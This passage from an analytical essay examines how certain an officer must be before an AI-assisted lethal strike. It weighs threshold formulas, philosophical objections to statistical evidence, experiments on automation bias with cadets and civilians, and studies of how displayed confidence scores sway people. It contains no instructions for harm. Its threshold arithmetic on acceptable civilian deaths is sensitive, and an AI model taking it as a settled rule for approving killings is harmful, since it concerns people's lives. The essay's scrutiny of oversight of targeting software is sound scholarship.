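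Schmitt's argument about valuable targets fits the formula, since a larger M lowers the threshold. He adds that attackers should discount a target's value by the chance that destroying it won't have the intended effect. If killing a fighter has only a 50% chance of disrupting his unit, M falls by half and the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%. Schmitt and Schauss use their own formulas to show how these factors interact, but they warn against reducing a targeting decision to a mechanical calculation.

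The formula also sets no minimum level of certainty. If sparing a fighter were four times as bad as killing a civilian, the threshold would be 20%, and an officer could kill a man who was probably a civilian. Haque (2012) makes this objection to what he calls the "Balancing Approach" in *Killing in the Fog of War*. He would forbid soldiers to kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much is at stake. Above that minimum, the certainty required would rise with the harm a mistake would do, and killing would count as worse than letting die. Except in rare cases, he would allow the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat only if there is "conclusive reason" to believe that person is a combatant.

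*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) proposes a simpler minimum, a preponderance of the evidence, and argues that giving killing extra weight above that minimum counts the same consideration twice. If preponderance means more than 50%, the officer has to meet both that threshold and the one set by the formula. The minimum then matters only when M is greater than C, as it might be for a suspected suicide bomber approaching a crowd. For most targets, the ratio of M to C would still determine how certain the officer must be.

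Schmitt and Schauss describe another part of Haque's test of reasonable belief. Besides pointing clearly towards the man being a lawful target, the evidence must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. A single score can't show both, because a 95% from a model tested on seven phones looks the same on the screen as a 95% from a model tested on seven thousand.

### Probabilities drawn from group traits

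Some philosophers argue that a high probability can be the wrong kind of evidence even when the figure is correct. In L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 example, only 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid to get in. Any one spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, but few people think the organiser should win a lawsuit against him on that basis. In Charles Nesson's 1979 example, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other one hides, and nothing shows which prisoner hid. Each is 96% likely to be guilty, but most people would refuse to convict any of them. Many of the same people would convict on the word of an eyewitness who was right less than 96% of the time.

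Judith Jarvis Thomson offered an explanation in her 1986 article *Liability and Individualized Evidence*. She thought that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute, as when a witness remembers an event because she saw it. She was writing about courts, but her argument can be extended to a strike:

1. Attackers may kill a man only if they have evidence that he in particular is a lawful target.
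2. Evidence is about him in particular only if it has a causal connection to whatever makes him a lawful target, such as his joining an armed group or firing at troops.
3. Traits that he shares with many other people, such as his age, his district and his circle of acquaintances, have no such connection. They show only what share of similar people are fighters.
4. A rise in that share from 60% to 95% does not create the connection.
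5. A probability that rests only on shared traits therefore can't justify killing him, however high it is.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a related account in 2012, based on whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation had been false. An honest eyewitness would probably not have described a prisoner striking the guard if that prisoner had been hiding. But the figure of 24 in 25 would be the same whether he took part or hid. They also worried about incentives, because a prisoner who expects to be convicted either way has less reason to stay out of the attack. The same concern applies in war if a program lists men because of their relatives and phone contacts, since those men can't protect themselves by refusing to fight.

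The usual reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. Frederick Schauer argued in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that supposedly individual evidence also depends on generalisations. A court that trusts an eyewitness relies on how often such witnesses are right at that distance and in that light. Courts also accept DNA matches, whose force comes from how few other people would match. Refusing statistical evidence can also lead to more wrongful deaths. An army that rejects a calibrated 95% estimate based on traits but accepts a calibrated 90% estimate based on sightings will wrongly kill ten civilians in every 100 strikes instead of five.

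This reply defeats the absolute conclusion in step 5. It is a weaker answer to Enoch and his colleagues, because a probability can be accurate for a group even when the group's innocent members have no way to show that they are different.

### Two people who score 95%

A calibrated model could score two men at 95% on different kinds of evidence. One man's score comes from his contacts and phone habits. The other's comes from drone footage that appears to show him firing at soldiers, with a 5% chance that the software has misread the picture. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the simple formula permits both strikes, but Thomson's argument would permit only the strike on the man who seems to be firing.

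The formula also accounts for much of the difference once it includes the circumstances. Soldiers under fire may die if they spare the gunman, so M is higher in his case, and they have no time to check. The other man is at home, where analysts can watch him for another day. If his chance of escape is the 20% used above, the threshold for killing him is about 98%, and the probability that he is a legitimate target is lower than that. The factors in the American manual and Haque's rule about people who pose no immediate threat also support requiring more certainty before killing the man at home.

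Suppose both men are about to disappear, neither is an immediate threat and no further checks are possible, so the cases differ only in the kind of evidence. The formula now treats them alike, but there is still reason to trust the phone-based score less. It depends heavily on the local base rate, far more than a picture of a man firing a rifle does. Its mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people, such as journalists, doctors and relatives of fighters. These are partly doubts about whether the true probability is 95%, and a believer in decision theory can accept them all.

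Thomson's distinction is also less clear for phone records than for the spectators at the rodeo. A courier may change SIM cards often because he is a courier, so the habit is causally connected to his role, but his age and district would be the same if he were a civilian. An analyst can ask whether each input would probably have been different for a civilian. The calls and travel of Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist flagged by SKYNET, probably would not have been. A high score that rests mainly on such inputs justifies looking for evidence of what the man has done, but it is weak grounds for approving a strike.

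### Certainty about identity and limits on civilian deaths

The discussion so far concerns whether the target is who the attacker thinks he is, while proportionality concerns the other people the strike may kill or injure. Schmitt treats these questions separately, as did the 2013 American policy, which required near certainty about the target and also near certainty that non-combatants would not be hurt. Certainty that a man is a senior commander doesn't make it lawful to kill any number of his neighbours, and a guess about who he is isn't enough even if nobody else is nearby. The civilian-death limits reported in Gaza concern bystanders, so they don't set how sure an officer must be about the target.

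A mistaken identification also makes the proportionality estimate wrong. Suppose a commander approves 100 strikes, each on a man who is a fighter with 90% probability, and planners correctly expect two bystanders to die in each. The files show 200 expected civilian deaths, but the correct figure is 210, because on average ten of the targets are civilians too. Of the 200 bystanders, 20 are expected to die in strikes that hit no fighter, so the military advantage that was supposed to justify their deaths does not exist.

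Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue in *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Articles of War, 2026) that states are assessing proportionality, and accepting some civilian harm, before they complete the slower precautions that the law requires first. They don't give figures for how often this happens. If they are right, a low estimate of bystander deaths could make a strike look acceptable before anyone has properly established who the target is.

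The two limits can also imply very different values for a civilian's life. A commander who demands 90% certainty about identity treats the mistaken killing of a civilian as nine times as bad as a fighter's escape. If he also accepts the deaths of two bystanders to kill one ordinary fighter, he treats each of those deaths as at most half as bad as the fighter's escape. He therefore treats a mistaken killing as at least 18 times as bad as a bystander's death. Part of this difference may be defensible, since both the law and Haque distinguish between attacking a person deliberately and killing someone as a side effect. But a commander who is strict about identity and lax about bystanders may still kill far more civilians than one would expect from the 90% requirement alone.

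## Whether people follow machine advice in targeting

An officer can still reject a name that scores above the threshold. Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical writers often expect her review to become little more than a rubber stamp, frequently without experimental evidence. Three recent experiments on simulated decisions to kill provide some evidence, but their results conflict. In one, people followed the machine, in another they trusted it less than a human analyst, and in the third they seem to have ignored it.

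### Telling justified reliance from automation bias

Since agreement rates alone can't reveal automation bias, the useful cases are the ones in which the officer and the machine disagree. Suppose she must choose between "fighter" and "civilian". On her own she is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is:

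m(1 − h) ÷ (m(1 − h) + h(1 − m))

For an officer who is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Machine's accuracy | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 98% |

When they disagree, she should usually accept the 90% machine's answer but keep her own over the 50% machine's. If she changed her answer in 60% of disagreements with each machine, she would be changing it too rarely with the first and too often with the second. These are averages, so she may still have good reason to keep her answer on a target she saw clearly.

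To tell justified reliance from automation bias, an experimenter therefore needs cases with known answers, a measure of how well people do without the advice, and advice of known accuracy that is sometimes wrong. The experimenter also needs to know what participants believed about the machine, because someone who follows bad advice because the experimenter called it excellent has made a reasonable mistake. Testing whether people trust or distrust advice because it comes from a machine also requires giving other participants the same advice from a human.

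### Advice that is right half the time

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian ally symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with their first answer in half of the rounds, at random. It had introduced itself as fallible, and participants never learned whether their answers were right.

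When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answers 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. They changed their decision to fire or withdraw about as often, in 61.9% and 66.7% of disagreements. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, even though its agreement gave no information about whether they were right.

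When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it was worse than chance. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports this as a fall from about 70% to about 50% in people's final choices. That overstates the overall loss of accuracy, because the robot agreed in the other half of the rounds and did little harm there. By a rough calculation, accuracy over all rounds was 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

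Since people in the laboratory were right 72% of the time, the robot was right in only about 28% of their disagreements. They gave way in 58% of them, far more often than its accuracy warranted, which is automation bias. But they had little chance of finding out how inaccurate the robot was. It disagreed with them half the time, which was only a weak clue, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest it might have made them suspect a fault. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with them in about four rounds out of 12, and this one, whose advice was random, disagreed in about six. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They seem to have followed it because they assumed, without evidence, that it was good at the task.

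In the laboratory, people followed the machine's advice selectively. Those who changed their answers had given their first answer an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Participants also gave up an "enemy" answer more readily than an "ally" answer, so they were easier to talk out of a strike than into one.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In one online version, it was a box with a camera that displayed only "enemy" or "ally" in text, which is closer to a military screen than a talking humanoid is. People still changed their answers 65.1% of the time when it disagreed with them.

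The participants were a university sample and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real target identification. No participants received the same random advice from a human partner, so the study cannot rule out that people would defer just as much to a confident stranger.

An Australian experiment also used advice that was wrong about half the time, but the result was very different. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al. (2026) asked 81 officer cadets to play a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone), and the cadet had to shoot or hold fire. About a third of the clips had correct labels imitating the output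 of image-recognition software, a third had incorrect labels and a third had none. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets.

| Label | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

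The paper assigns these figures to only one of its two sets of clips, but their averages match its totals for both sets together. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, and on blurred footage the cadets did best with incorrect ones. The labels were no more reliable than a coin toss, so it was sensible to ignore them, and the result isn't evidence of algorithm aversion.

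The cadets did need reliable help, though, for example with a set of clips that featured an oddly shaped camera. For clear footage with an incorrect label, the paper's statistical model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision when a man in military clothing held a rifle, and a 32% chance when he held the camera. The correct decision in the camera case was to hold fire, so the model implies that about two thirds of cadets would have shot him. A correct label made no measurable difference to that result.

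Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets were reluctant to shoot. They report that on clear footage the cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Weapons and harmless objects appeared equally often, so those rates would give an overall accuracy of 82.5%, but the paper reports 77.6%. The figures do fit that total if they are shares of the cadets' own choices, so that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, 31% of the shots were at somebody holding a camera or a phone, and the cadets' main problem was that they shot too readily.

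The sample was also too small to rule out a real effect of the labels. For the man with the rifle on blurred footage, the model's estimated probability of a correct decision was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label, but even this gap was not statistically significant.

The cadets could look at the object for themselves, and many reported that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed the first mistake. Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a symbol that had vanished, so they had no way to notice mistakes. This is probably the main reason the cadets ignored random advice and Holbrook's participants followed it.

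In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the cadets in the same Australian experiment discounted the labels because the briefing had warned that the labels could be wrong. Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning about itself and people still followed its advice, so a warning can't be the whole explanation. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust what they see for themselves more than second-hand information, which fits both experiments better.

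### A machine compared with a human analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports a much larger study that is closer to real targeting. The team built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a survey in which participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target.

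Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine rather than a human, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The paper's abstract reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", and Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

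The abstract doesn't give the size of the gap. A difference of three percentage points would hardly change a bombing campaign, while one of 30 points might. The abstract also doesn't mention whether the replica displayed a confidence score, so we can't infer from the result how officers respond to one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose showing confidence values in future experiments, which would be closer to what researchers at West Point have studied.

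Officers can trust human analysts more than a machine and still approve too many of the machine's proposed strikes. Suppose half of the proposed strikes from each source deserve approval, and officers approve 80% of the analysts' proposals and 70% of the machine's. They approve fewer of the machine's proposals, but still far too many. To rule out automation bias, the experimenter would have to compare approvals with the correct decisions, not just with approvals for another source.

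The preference also may not be algorithm aversion in the sense used so far, because it may be justified. An officer may be right to believe that a new system misidentifies people more often than an experienced analyst does. The Israeli result is good evidence that military personnel trust the machine less in this setting, but weaker evidence that they trust it too little.

The finding about detail also calls for caution. A commenter on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says the extra detail was three points of source data that appeared in the second experiment. If the effect rests on comparing the two experiments, other differences between them may have helped to close the gap. More detail could also lead to worse decisions. Three pieces of source data might help an officer notice that the target is a journalist, but if all three come from the same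 phone records, they might reassure the officer about a wrong target.

Shereshevsky himself asks readers to treat the findings with caution because they come from a single study "with clear limitations". He wants further research on the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these results comes from what each experiment compared. Holbrook and colleagues compared people's answers before and after advice, *Black Box Warfare* compared machine intelligence with human intelligence, and the Australian team compared correct, incorrect and missing labels. All three results could be true of the same officer, who might defer to a robot when her own memory is vague, prefer an analyst's report to a program's, and ignore a label when she can see the object herself.

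The experiments also differed in whether they asked people to identify a symbol in a picture, which is a factual question, or to decide whether to approve a strike that may kill civilians, which is partly a moral one. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often doubted the machine's moral understanding. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". People's accounts of their own trust may not match their behaviour, but a distinction between factual and moral questions would help explain why Israeli personnel were warier of the machine when more civilians were at risk.

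Holbrook's participants gave way more often when they were less sure, which gives some direct support to the idea that uncertainty about the evidence makes people defer. The Australian team tested this idea by blurring its footage, and more cadets then said that the labels had affected them. For instance, the share who said that incorrect labels had a negative effect rose from 34.2% to 45.2%. However, the labels had no significant effect on the cadets' decisions. This is a weak test because the blurred round had only 27 cadets. People can also still check a label against a blurred picture, so blurring may not produce the kind of uncertainty that makes them defer.

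People defer to machines even when the stakes are high. Before Holbrook's task, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. High stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing, though. An officer who fears killing civilians will look distrustful of the machine if it recommends a strike and compliant if it recommends holding fire. But this caution can't fully explain the Israeli result. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from humans, so something about the machine as a source must have added to their reluctance.

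Time pressure is a less convincing explanation for the differences. Holbrook's pictures flashed by, but participants could then think for as long as they liked, and they still deferred often. Some cadets complained that their 20-second clips were too slow and lacked urgency. People can clearly defer to a machine without a deadline. A deadline might still make them rely on it more, but neither experiment varied the time available for a decision.

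The number of decisions could matter more in war than in these experiments. Holbrook's participants and the Australian cadets made only 12 decisions each, too few to show what happens after hundreds. At 20 seconds per name, one officer would need about 206 hours to review a list of 37,000 people. At half an hour per name, she would need 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work, so she could not check most of the list properly even if she distrusted every entry.

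Participants may also behave differently because researchers are watching. This doesn't easily explain why Holbrook's participants followed the advice and the cadets did not, since both groups knew they were in an experiment. It might explain part of the difference between *Black Box Warfare* and a real campaign, an objection that another reader of Schneier's post raised. An officer answering a survey about a hypothetical strike may want to appear careful, and she is under no pressure from a commander to produce more targets by evening.

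### Rapid approval in wartime

Accounts from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli experiment. Fortune (2024) relayed claims by unnamed intelligence officers that staff spent seconds on each target from the Lavender system and mostly confirmed that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify these accounts. The Israeli military replied at the time that it directs its strikes only at military targets. The military also maintains that trained people make the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

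Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, a quick approval doesn't show whether the person approving trusted the software. Someone might approve a name in 20 seconds because he trusts it, or he might distrust it but have orders from his commander to get through the list. Training officers to be more sceptical could help in the first case but would achieve little in the second, because the commander has already decided how much checking each name will get.

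The experiment and the wartime accounts can therefore both be right, because Israeli personnel may prefer human intelligence when they have time to consider a single strike but still approve machine-generated names quickly under orders. Testing this would require the military's records of what the software recommended, how long each review lasted and what the officer decided, along with later findings about who the targets were.

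Distrust of the machine may not reduce the number of strikes if the machine proposes many more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, attributes much of the killing in Gaza to the unprecedented speed at which AI generated targets. Suppose officers approve 60% of ten targets proposed by analysts, but only 40% of 100 targets proposed by software. They would approve six of the analysts' targets and 40 of the software's. Shereshevsky, who found no automation bias in his own experiment, considers the growing number of targets a more profound risk, although he says this part of his argument is theoretical.

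## What a stated level of confidence changes

Targeting software can display a confidence score beside its answer, but the experiments described so far don't show how the score itself affects decisions. To isolate its effect, researchers have to keep the advice equally accurate and vary only the confidence stated with it. A few have done this, mostly with civilians and on tasks unrelated to killing.

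### How much a score should matter

A calibrated score should lead an officer to accept the machine's answer in some disagreements and keep her own in others. The earlier formula for disagreements also works for a single case if the score replaces the machine's overall accuracy. When the two disagree, the machine is more likely to be right than the officer if its score is higher than her own accuracy. An officer who is right 75% of the time should keep her own answer if the score is 0.6, because the machine then has only a 33% chance of being right. She should accept the machine's answer if the score is 0.9, because the chance is then 75%.

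An inflated score can lead an officer to make the wrong choice. If the program shows 0.8 for answers that are right only 70% of the time, the same officer would calculate a 57% chance that the machine is right and defer to it, when the true chance is 44%. Officers don't do this calculation in practice, but it shows why it matters whether people respond to a score and whether they notice when it is too high.

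### A sentence about testing

The most direct military evidence comes from an experiment that used a sentence instead of a numerical confidence score. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians who, to match the cadets, were all aged 25 or under and had attended university. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

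In each of ten rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The "high-confidence" adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and the "low-confidence" adviser as "still undergoing testing". Participants saw no percentage, and the description applied to the adviser in general, not to the particular aircraft.

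The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of high-confidence rounds and 4.6% of low-confidence rounds. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in high-confidence rounds (11.7%) as in low-confidence rounds (11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group.

The paper's text puts the overall rate of changed answers at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but its tables give 14% and 23%, and it does not explain the difference. The contrast between the two descriptions is therefore more informative than the exact rates. Even at the higher figure, the cadets changed their answers far less often than Holbrook's participants. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it disagreed with the first answer in about half the rounds, and 14% of all rounds is at most about 28% of disagreements.

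Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the descriptions as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is reasonable to rely more on a well-tested system, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. The result therefore also suggests that a developer's unsupported assurance could influence them as much as a true one.

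The cadets' sensitivity to the descriptions may also come more from skill at the task than from military training. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the young civilians got 52%, which is close to guessing. In the full nine-country survey, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. People who did badly in practice changed theirs at about the same rate for both. Across all the rounds with AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn found that the high-confidence description raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points, about half as much as making the aircraft harder to identify. The description's effect was larger among people who already trusted AI.

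The evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice is better. They switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. However, the surveys were three years apart, and public familiarity with AI grew in between.

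The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which it calls algorithm aversion, but its numbers do not support this reading. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. A cadet can only reject correct advice after first giving a wrong answer, so the cadets would have to have answered wrongly at first in about 89% of those 258 rounds. That is hard to believe, because they got 77% right in practice. The count probably includes cadets who were right the first time and kept their answer.

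### Knowing how reliable an aid is

Armies have also tested devices that help soldiers tell friends from enemies. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a test in which twelve American military police fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. They also wore goggles that impaired their vision to different degrees. The test can show the effect of a less reliable aid, but not the effect of soldiers knowing how reliable it is.

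Wang, Jamieson and Hollands examined the second question in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Their simulated aid recognised friendly soldiers by their transponders and showed "unknown" for everyone else, including friendly soldiers whose transponders had failed. An "unknown" is therefore stronger evidence of an enemy when transponders rarely fail. They varied the aid's reliability for all 24 participants but told only half of them what it was. Participants who were told adjusted their readiness to treat a target as hostile more appropriately than those who were not.

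This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give soldiers honest test results, but the figure described the aid as a whole, and the researchers knew it was correct. A score beside a name is a claim about one person, and the officer usually can't check it.

### Scores on individual cases

Researchers have studied case-by-case scores mainly with civilians. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated.

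Without the score, participants relied on the model about equally often regardless of its confidence. With the score, they relied on it much more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it slightly less when it was below 60%. The formula recommends this pattern. It also appeared when participants had to decide, without seeing the model's answer, whether to let the model make the prediction, so some of them delegated because of a high score alone.

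Their final predictions were no more accurate, though. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. When participants rejected the model's answer because of a low score, their own answers were on average no better. For targeting, this suggests that sending low-scoring names to a human helps only if that person has information the model lacks, such as a report from a source who knows the target.

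Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status from it. This made no significant difference to how much those participants relied on the model. But the model was almost as accurate without that information, so this was a weak test of what a well-informed human could add.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They asked 126 online participants to identify whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the last. The differences between groups can therefore be attributed to the displayed confidence.

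| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Wrong advice followed | Gain in accuracy over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 41% | 7.2 points |

People followed wrong advice almost 50% more often when the displayed confidence was raised by ten points. Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores realised that the AI was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. They got no feedback on their answers, much as an officer may never learn who was killed in a strike.

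Ten points is also a small error compared with that of the Air Force program described earlier, whose confidence may have exceeded its accuracy by about 65 points. People might notice an error that large more easily, so the effect may not grow in proportion to the error.

Scores that were too low reduced participants' accuracy about as much as scores that were too high. In a city quiz, these errors are equally bad. In targeting, wrongly killing a civilian may be far worse than letting a fighter escape, so two errors that reduce accuracy by the same amount can cause very different amounts of harm.

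Warning people did not solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues explained whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during ten practice photographs. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI now recognised that it was overconfident, and they followed wrong advice 32% of the time, compared with 41% without the warning. But they also lost faith in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more correct advice. Their overall gain in accuracy, 8.0 points, was not significantly better than without the warning.

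An officer who learns that a program's scores are inflated might reject correct identifications along with wrong ones. That could still be an improvement, depending on how she weighs the errors, because rejecting a correct identification may do less harm than killing a civilian.

### Professionals and high scores

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied 28 clinicians who used an AI system to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The system was about 81% accurate and, in some stages of the study, displayed a percentage for each diagnosis.

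When the top percentage was below 90%, the clinicians trusted the system less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no percentages. The drops in trust and agreement were small, less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The images with low scores may have been harder, which would make a careful clinician slower and more doubtful regardless of the percentage shown. Every participant went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the results.

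According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, but the detailed results are weaker. Scores of 90% or more had no statistically significant effect on trust or agreement. They were associated with a drop in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points, which the paper reports as significant, yet it reports a drop of 8.7 points for low scores as not significant. That combination is very unlikely in a single statistical model with groups of similar size, and two swapped entries in the results table would explain it. The study is therefore poor evidence that high scores make professionals careless, though it is reasonable evidence that low scores make them more careful.

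If the software hides every name scored below a threshold of 90, the officer never sees the kind of score that made the clinicians slow down. She also cannot treat high and low scores differently, as Zhang's participants did, because she sees only high ones. The difference between 92 and 96 may be of little use to her, especially if the model is overconfident.

### Numbers instead of words

People also use percentages in military decisions when no machine is involved. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the house at 60%, while other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". He approved the raid anyway, but the troops he sent could see who was there before they fired, which isn't possible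 when dropping a bomb.

Many intelligence officials fear that a figure like 60% makes a guess look scientific. In a 2015 memorandum, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether the fear was justified in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They gave people fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Some participants read estimates in words, such as "likely", and others read the equivalent percentage, such as 65%. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they wanted to wait for more information.

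If numbers create false certainty, they should have increased support for acting and reduced the wish to wait. On the whole, the opposite happened:

| Participants and scenario | Change in support with numbers instead of words |
|---|---|
| 1,458 members of the public, all scenarios | −0.45 |
| The same members of the public, drone strike | −0.35 |
| 208 national security officials, all scenarios | −0.10 (not significant) |
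| The same officials, drone strike | −0.08 (not significant) |
| The same officials, hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 other officials, hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.81 |

In the last group, the wish to delay also rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Under the law of targeting, an officer in doubt should similarly get more information if she feasibly can. One plausible explanation is that readers can imagine a strong case when they see "likely", but find it hard to ignore the remaining 35% when they see "65%".

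The abstract states without qualification that numbers made decision makers less willing to support risky actions. For professionals, the evidence comes mainly from one version of the hostage rescue, although two separate groups of officials responded to it similarly, which is reassuring. The officials' result for the drone strike is too imprecise to show whether numbers raised or lowered support, because it is compatible with either a fall of about half a point or a rise of about 0.4. The public became more cautious about the drone strike overall, but not when the odds looked favourable.

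That exception limits what the study shows about confidence scores. In the rescue scenario, the chance that the hostages were in the suspected place was 50%, 65% or 80%. Targeting software with a high threshold shows only names with scores such as 93 or 97, which leave an officer little visible doubt to prompt caution. The study's estimates also came from human analysts, and it compared numbers with words, whereas an officer whose screen shows "0.97" might otherwise have seen no estimate at all.

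In the same research, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities themselves. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, especially if they were poor at the task. An analyst who adds her own percentage to a target folder could therefore put a second inflated number beside the machine's. Her overconfidence may be easier to correct than the machine's. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied the judgments of 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

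### From the number to the strike

None of these studies covers the whole path from a machine's score to a decision to kill:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Participants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | A sentence about testing | Cadets and civilians | Whether an aircraft was friendly |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether people knew the aid's reliability | People in a simulation | Whether a target was hostile |
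| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a score appeared | Online workers | A person's income |
| Li and colleagues | How high the scores were | Online participants | The city in a photograph |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Whether percentages appeared | Clinicians | A diagnosis |
| Friedman and colleagues | Words or numbers from human analysts | Officials and the public | Whether to support a military action |

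The best-tested finding is that people follow a machine's advice more when its stated confidence is higher, and most of them don't notice when that confidence is moderately inflated. Li's experiment is the strongest evidence for this because the AI was equally accurate in every group. It is reasonable to expect some of the same effect in officers, since cadets responded even to a vague sentence about testing.

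The link between relying on a score and approving a strike is an inference. An officer may accept that a man is probably a fighter and still refuse to have him killed, because of the risk to his neighbours or because she wants to wait another day. Li and colleagues suggest that people may be more conservative in medical and military decisions than in their experiment. But an officer under pressure to produce targets could welcome a high score as a reason to stop checking. These studies do not show which influence is stronger.

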